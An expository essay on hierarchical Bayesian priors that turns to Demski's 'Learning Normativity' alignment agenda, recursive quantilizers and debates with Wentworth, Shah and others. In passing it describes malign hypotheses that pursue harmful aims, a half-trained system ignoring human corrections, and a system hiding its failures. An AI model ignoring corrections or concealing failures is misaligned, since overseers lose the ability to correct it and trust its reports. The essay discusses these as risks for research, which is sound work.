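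The top layer loses its influence here because each added layer makes the prior for $\theta_1$ vaguer. With eleven layers, the estimate of 5.5 is almost equal to the raw measurement, so the hierarchy has hardly helped. As the number of layers grows without limit, the probability that $\theta_1$ lies in any given finite interval approaches zero. Savage's limit exists for each interval, but together the limits don't form an ordinary distribution. The endless normal chain therefore leaves the reasoner with no usable prior, unlike the coin example, which settled on a useful value of 0.6.

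All of this depends on the variances being fixed and equal. If they instead halve at each step up (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), the prior variance of $\theta_1$ never reaches 2, and $m$ keeps more than a third of the weight however long the chain is.

DeGroot told the Valencia conference that he and Prem Goel had proved a more general result. By several standard measures, the information a reasoner can expect to gain about a layer decreases with its distance from the data. A high layer affects the data only through the layers below it, so the data can't carry more information about it than about those layers. DeGroot's example was his own height, which is evidence about his father's height and weaker evidence about his grandfather's. In the normal chain with ten layers, one measurement carries 1.73 bits of information about the bottom layer and 0.07 about the top.

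Goel and DeGroot's result is only about how much a reasoner can learn about a layer. A wrong assumption at a layer that is hard to learn about can still have a large effect on the answer.

### A variance estimated from few groups

Suppose an evaluation like the one in New York covered only four hospitals. Their scores are 1.6, 0.4, −0.8 and −0.8, each with an error variance of 1, and the state average is zero. The squared scores add up to 4, which is about what luck alone would produce. As before, the reasoner has to learn $A$, the variance in true quality, which sets the shrinkage $B = 1/(1+A)$.

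A flat hyperprior on $A$ treats all variances alike, and a flat hyperprior on $B$ treats all degrees of shrinkage alike. Both look neutral, but they disagree by a factor of two about a hospital that scored 1.6:

| Hyperprior | Estimate with four hospitals | Estimate with forty hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on $A$ | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| Flat on $B$ | 0.54 | 0.24 |

The last column assumes forty hospitals whose squared scores add up to 40, so that the average spread is the same. The gap between the two estimates falls from 0.51 to 0.06, because forty scores give much more information about $A$ than four do. With only two hospitals, the flat hyperprior on $A$ yields no estimate, because large variances fit the data too well for the posterior probabilities to have a finite total.

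Stan's guide warns that a hyperprior often governs only a handful of lower-level parameters, so the statistician has to check that the posterior is proper and doesn't depend too heavily on the hyperprior's wide tails. Melvin Novick told the Valencia conference that flat priors on the final layer can produce very poor results, sometimes worse than the plug-in method, which he considered a mild form of cheating. To choose the top layer more carefully, he suggested using a judgement about one member of a group to help set the prior for the whole group. If someone has no reason to distinguish between the members, their uncertainty about any one of them should match how much they think the members vary.

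Tom Leonard raised the same weakness with Good, for models in which the data never rule out very large values of the hyperparameter. With the coin from the first section, for example, seven heads in ten tosses has a probability of 0.091 under a Beta($a$, $a$) prior when $a$ is 1, and the probability approaches 0.117 as $a$ grows without limit. A hyperprior with enough weight on values of $a$ above a million would therefore make the reasoner treat the coin as fair, and ten tosses could do little to change that. Leonard argued that even a tiny bump in the hyperprior, at a large enough value of the hyperparameter, could substantially change the results.

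Good replied that he had long known this, and that it happens only with ridiculous hyperpriors. He added that anyone who abandoned layered models for that reason should also abandon statistics and science, since a ridiculous prior can outweigh any evidence. He was right about bumps at a million. But neither hyperprior for the four hospitals is ridiculous. Adding a layer to choose between them would not help much, because four scores provide hardly any evidence about which is better. The statistician needs outside knowledge of how much hospitals usually differ.

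### Learning at every level

In these models the statistician still supplies the top layer. Demski set out a plan for avoiding this in *Learning Normativity* (2020), a research agenda for AI. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, or roughly what people mean by "should".

Demski's main example is language. People make mistakes when they speak and write, so correct English is not simply whatever people say. Fluent speakers can usually recognise an error, but not always. Grammar books contain useful rules, but nobody has fully listed the exceptions. Nearly everyone learns a language even though these sources, while informative, are not completely reliable. He wants a machine that could learn what people value in the same way.

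Such a machine could not treat any piece of feedback as certain. Jeffrey's rule would let a teacher say that a picture is 90% likely to show a cat, but the teacher would have to get that number right. Demski prefers to have the teacher specify only how strong the evidence is, for example nine to one in favour of a cat, and have the machine combine it with all its other information.

He also wants the machine to be able to relearn what the feedback means. It might discover that a teacher gives worse labels just before lunch, or that people use "weird" sometimes to mean unusual and sometimes to mean bad. If it stops finding the distinction between fruit and vegetables useful, it should still keep the information in labels that relied on that distinction. In the speaker model, by contrast, the learner could only revise its beliefs about which of two predefined kinds of speaker it had.

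Nobody can write down human values precisely, so one might build a machine to learn them. Someone then has to specify how the machine should learn, and could try to have it learn that too. Demski thinks each step in this regress gains something, because people have useful things to teach at every level, but also leaves something new to specify. He therefore wants the machine to learn at all levels at once.

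A machine with infinitely many levels can learn at all of them only if lessons from one level carry over to others. For instance, a preference for simple explanations is useful at almost every level. People should also be able to comment on how the machine reached an answer, and the part that handles these comments must itself be open to comment.

### Why deleting a bad hypothesis helps its relatives

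Ordinary Bayesian learning has difficulty with feedback on reasoning. Suppose a prior over computer programs gives shorter programs more probability. Programs that begin with the same code form a family, and a family can work like a layer, since the opening code can determine what the rest means. Now suppose people inspect one program and find it malign, meaning it predicts well but pursues a harmful aim. They delete it and hope the learner will also assign less probability to similar programs.

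Deleting a bad program raises the probability of each of its surviving relatives. Suppose the bad program has a probability of 0.2, two relatives have 0.1 each, and unrelated programs have the other 0.6. After the deletion, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.8, so the machine divides each by 0.8 to make them add up to one. Each surviving relative rises from 0.1 to 0.125, even though the family's total falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

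The marble learner generalised from one bag to another because its model had a hyperparameter shared by all the bags. Deleting a program removes only that program, because nothing in the prior connects its faults to those of its relatives. To make that connection, the designer has to add a variable for the quality of the family. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every program in the family is malign, and otherwise each program independently has a 10% chance of being malign. Finding one malign program then raises the probability that the next is malign from 0.55 to 0.92.

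That works, but the designer chose the variable, the even chance and the 10%. Demski could not see how to add such quality judgements without creating a new top level that feedback cannot change.

### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's first attempt at a solution uses quantilizers, which are systems that optimise only mildly. A quantilizer has a value function for scoring options and a "safe" distribution that rarely produces a catastrophic option. It picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1% of the options the safe distribution would produce, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring option. If that distribution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a catastrophe, the risk after selection is at most 1 in 100, even if all the catastrophic options have high scores.

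In the recursive version, the system also learns the value function, the safe distribution and the percentage. Each candidate is a bundle that contains all three, together with an answer to whatever question people have asked. The procedure is:

1. Begin with an initial distribution over bundles.
2. Draw three bundles from it. Take the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the percentage from the third.
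3. Run a quantilizer with these settings to select a new bundle.
4. Repeat this to build up a new distribution over bundles, and use that distribution for the next round.
5. Stop when another round would leave the distribution unchanged, then draw a bundle and use its answer.

The final distribution is a fixed point, meaning that adding another level of learning doesn't change it, so this single distribution can represent the whole infinite tower of levels. Feedback at any level is evidence for or against certain bundles, and the system shifts probability away from initial distributions that lead to bad bundles.

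But a fixed point may be a bad one, as a much simpler process shows. In this process, every candidate is either good or bad, and each new candidate has the quality of the majority of three drawn from the previous round. If 60% are good at the start, 65% are good after one round and more than 99% after six. If only 40% start out good, fewer than 1% are good after six. All good and all bad are fixed points, and the starting mixture determines which one the process reaches.

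Demski judged his design against his own requirements and found two serious failures. The system cannot relearn what feedback means, because the designer's rule for turning feedback into evidence about bundles never changes. The initial distribution may also be an untouchable top layer. Malign bundles in it could select innocent-looking but dangerous successors and then disappear, so feedback on the final distribution would not find them. People could delete them from the initial distribution, but nothing above it selects its members, so the system would learn no general lesson from the deletion.

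He suggested working directly with probabilities over the possible fixed points, so that a bundle found at the beginning would count as one found anywhere in the process. He did not know how to do this without first running the untrusted bundles.

### A second design

A few weeks later, Demski revised the model in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. People now supply a starting value function and a starting safe distribution, and the system applies their feedback literally in the first round. In later rounds, it uses value functions it has learned and can interpret the same feedback less literally. A person's correction always affects the outcome because it changes the first round, but the system can still conclude that the person did not mean exactly what they said.

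This improves on the first design, but only in the ideal case where people give all their feedback before the process starts. In practice, they would watch the system and correct it along the way. By then, a half-trained system might be sure that they were mistaken and ignore their corrections.

Demski also came to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point. A 1% risk may be acceptable once, but after a hundred rounds at 1% each, the limit on the total risk is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The total would stay below 2% if each round had half the risk of the one before, and he proposed a requirement of this kind in the comments. The system would then need to estimate the risk accurately from the beginning, and a single bad estimate could lead to catastrophe. A badly chosen value function could also select a worse one in the next round, and so on. Demski thought many other sets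 of values might be as consistent as ours and as stable once the system reaches them.

### Treating feedback as communication

John Wentworth, who helped develop the account of reward as evidence about one's values, proposed a different solution in the comments on the first post. The machine would start by assuming that someone is trying to tell it something, then infer what that person means from their choice of this message over the others they could have sent.

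His example comes from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick certain words. Suppose the clue is "blue" and the words could be "sky" and "sapphire" or "sky" and "water". The clue fits both pairs, so a partner who takes it literally would think them equally likely. But a player who wanted "sky" and "water" would probably have said "weather", so the answer is more likely to be "sky" and "sapphire". If that player would say "weather" 80% of the time and "blue" otherwise, the probability of "sky" and "sapphire" rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

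Each player can then reason about how the other will reason. Wentworth would again look for a fixed point, where the speaker chooses the message that works best given how the listener will interpret it. Because people are imperfect speakers, the machine would need a rough model of how they choose what to say. It could also treat its own source code as a message from its programmers, and recognise a bug as something they didn't mean.

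Demski agreed that his own design lacked this idea, and that a machine must realise that people are trying to communicate. But he objected that starting from this idea would build in one model of communication that the machine could never move beyond. Rereading its own code might let the machine revise that model, but he thought this would be very hard to achieve. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism, and said that essentially no theory showed that a machine could move beyond its first model. In the Codenames example, for instance, if the real player would have said "weather" only 10% of the time, the probability should have been 0.53, and a machine with a fixed figure of 80% would keep drawing the wrong conclusion.

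### How high people's feedback can go

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that people could give good feedback at very high levels. In an exchange under the second post, he asked what Demski would do if people could teach nothing useful at level six or above. If Demski would stop at level five, the infinite tower seemed pointless to Shah.

Demski agreed that people must be able to provide a good deal of information at several levels, but he wanted a system that could accept feedback at any level without requiring it at every level. He compared this to Bayes' rule, which applies to any evidence even though people only receive certain kinds. A lesson about not manipulating people, learned at low levels, might carry over to levels that nobody can think about clearly. At those levels, the system should reason as if people had given the feedback they would have given with better memories.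 It would first have to learn not to imitate the muddled answers people actually give.

Shah thought that a simple rule for interpreting feedback might be enough, since training with a crude rule can still produce a system with a more sophisticated understanding of people. One such rule, which the moral-learning model used, assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Demski answered that a very capable system relying on this rule would go wrong wherever mistakes are more common than correct choices. For example, if 70% of people fall for a misleading question, the rule implies that they prefer the wrong answer.

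They also disagreed about how long a method has to last. Shah would accept one that worked for now, even if it wouldn't work for arbitrarily capable systems, as long as people could notice when it began to fail and repair it. For example, a system could fall back on a safe default outside a list of approved situations, and people could extend the list as they gained confidence. Demski worried that a system even slightly more capable than any human could do great damage before anyone noticed. Shah's approach depends less on people's ability to judge abstract rules, which is an advantage if he is right about how limited that ability is. But as Shah pointed out, it works only if the system doesn't hide its failures.

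### What remains underneath

In response to Demski's *Normativity* (2020), a commenter called Bunthut objected that a learner able to revise everything is impossible. Bunthut argued that finding a fixed point requires a formal system, whose assumptions the learner then can't revise. If it really could revise anything, no rule of rationality would constrain it, and the only limits would be physical.

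Demski largely conceded the point. He compared his aim to a programmable computer, which has rigid hardware but can run almost any program. A Bayesian with a prior over all programs assumes more, because it can never learn to stop using Bayes' rule to compare them. Demski was looking for something in between, with a fixed mechanism that could still learn any way of choosing between hypotheses. In his view, that mechanism should build in as few assumptions as possible about what is true or good.

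Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and a co-author (2021) reviewed the agenda and found that the regress was still unsolved. If one level accepts feedback about itself, the regress stops, but the result depends heavily on where that level starts, and different self-examining learners may reach different conclusions. They also noted that combining all the levels is possible only if the useful information in them is finite, so that higher levels do not keep yielding more important lessons. This isn't guaranteed, since the top layer of the normal chain with shrinking variances keeps much of its influence at any distance. They also questioned the example of language, because journalists and novelists follow different standards, so there may be no single ideal of correct usage for a machine to approach.

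Another commenter on *Normativity* preferred an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared knowledge to a ship that its crew must rebuild at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Likewise, no belief or value has to stay fixed forever, but some have to stay fixed while the reasoner examines the rest. Demski did not object to this picture, and said one could unroll it into his hierarchy, with each level describing how to repair the one below. He wanted to do this because a crew can also make a ship worse, so they need some view of what counts as a repair before they pull up a plank.
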